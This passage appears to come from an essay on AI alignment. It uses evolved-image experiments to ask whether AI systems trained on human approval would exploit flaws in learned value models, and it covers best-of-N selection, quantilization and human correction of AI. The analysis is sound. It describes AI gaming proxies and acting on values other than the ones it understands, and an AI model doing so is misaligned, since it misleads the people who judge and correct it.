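Even a complete solution for images would not fully solve the problem for plans. When the aim is to make a picture look beautiful, the search is supposed to improve people's judgement of how it looks. For a plan, human judgement is itself only a proxy, because a plan can look good and turn out badly. In his debate with Erdil, Fernandez made the related point that people can recognise a face almost perfectly but are much worse at recognising a good state of the world. If developers train an AI on people's approval, it may learn to predict what people will approve of instead of what is good for them. It could then produce results that only look good, and new raters would approve of those too.

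Mistakes are also more serious when an AI makes important decisions than when it generates faces. Erdil guessed that one or two faces in a million from Grace's website would look badly wrong, which hardly matters because the owner can delete them and improve the generator. An AI that made a million important decisions with an error rate of one in a million would have a 63% chance of making at least one serious mistake. If it also searched a million plans for the highest score, there would be the same chance that at least one was badly overrated, and the AI would probably choose such a plan if there was one. A low average error rate is therefore much better evidence that a system is reliable if it samples than if it maximises.

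The analogy can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. An evolutionary algorithm maximises a score because somebody programmed it to, but an advanced AI may work differently. Grace describes systems that reliably tidy a house or run a social media account using a large set of learned responses, without looking for strange new ways to get a higher score. She expects companies to prefer such systems if maximisers keep producing results that their users don't want. A critic of Soares argued similarly that someone who wants a good relationship does not look for whatever would most strongly trigger their idea of one. Quantilization would limit how hard a system optimises its score.

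This is a good reason not to read every evolved image as a forecast about AI, but how far it applies depends on what developers build. Many already choose an AI system's answers by best-of-N selection with a reward model. The image experiments are relevant to such systems, and more so as the number of candidate answers grows.

Developers can also retrain a learned model of values as the system that uses it improves, as the defenders of diffusion planning proposed. As with ArtifactReward, though, somebody first has to notice the fault. In an earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace argues that the outcome depends on whether people correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence. She thinks there is a fair chance that they will, since laws and social pressure already restrain people and companies with bad aims. A reply to that post predicted that any maximiser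 would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. The image experiments support this prediction about maximisers, but they can't show how fast people would notice and correct the bugs in a system whose mistakes are harder to see.

Alongside his point about faces, Soares raised the problem of how to make an AI pursue a human concept once it has learned it. The images aren't evidence about this problem, whether the faces look flawless or monstrous, because an evolutionary algorithm has no goal apart from its fitness function. A trained AI could understand human values very well and still act on different ones.
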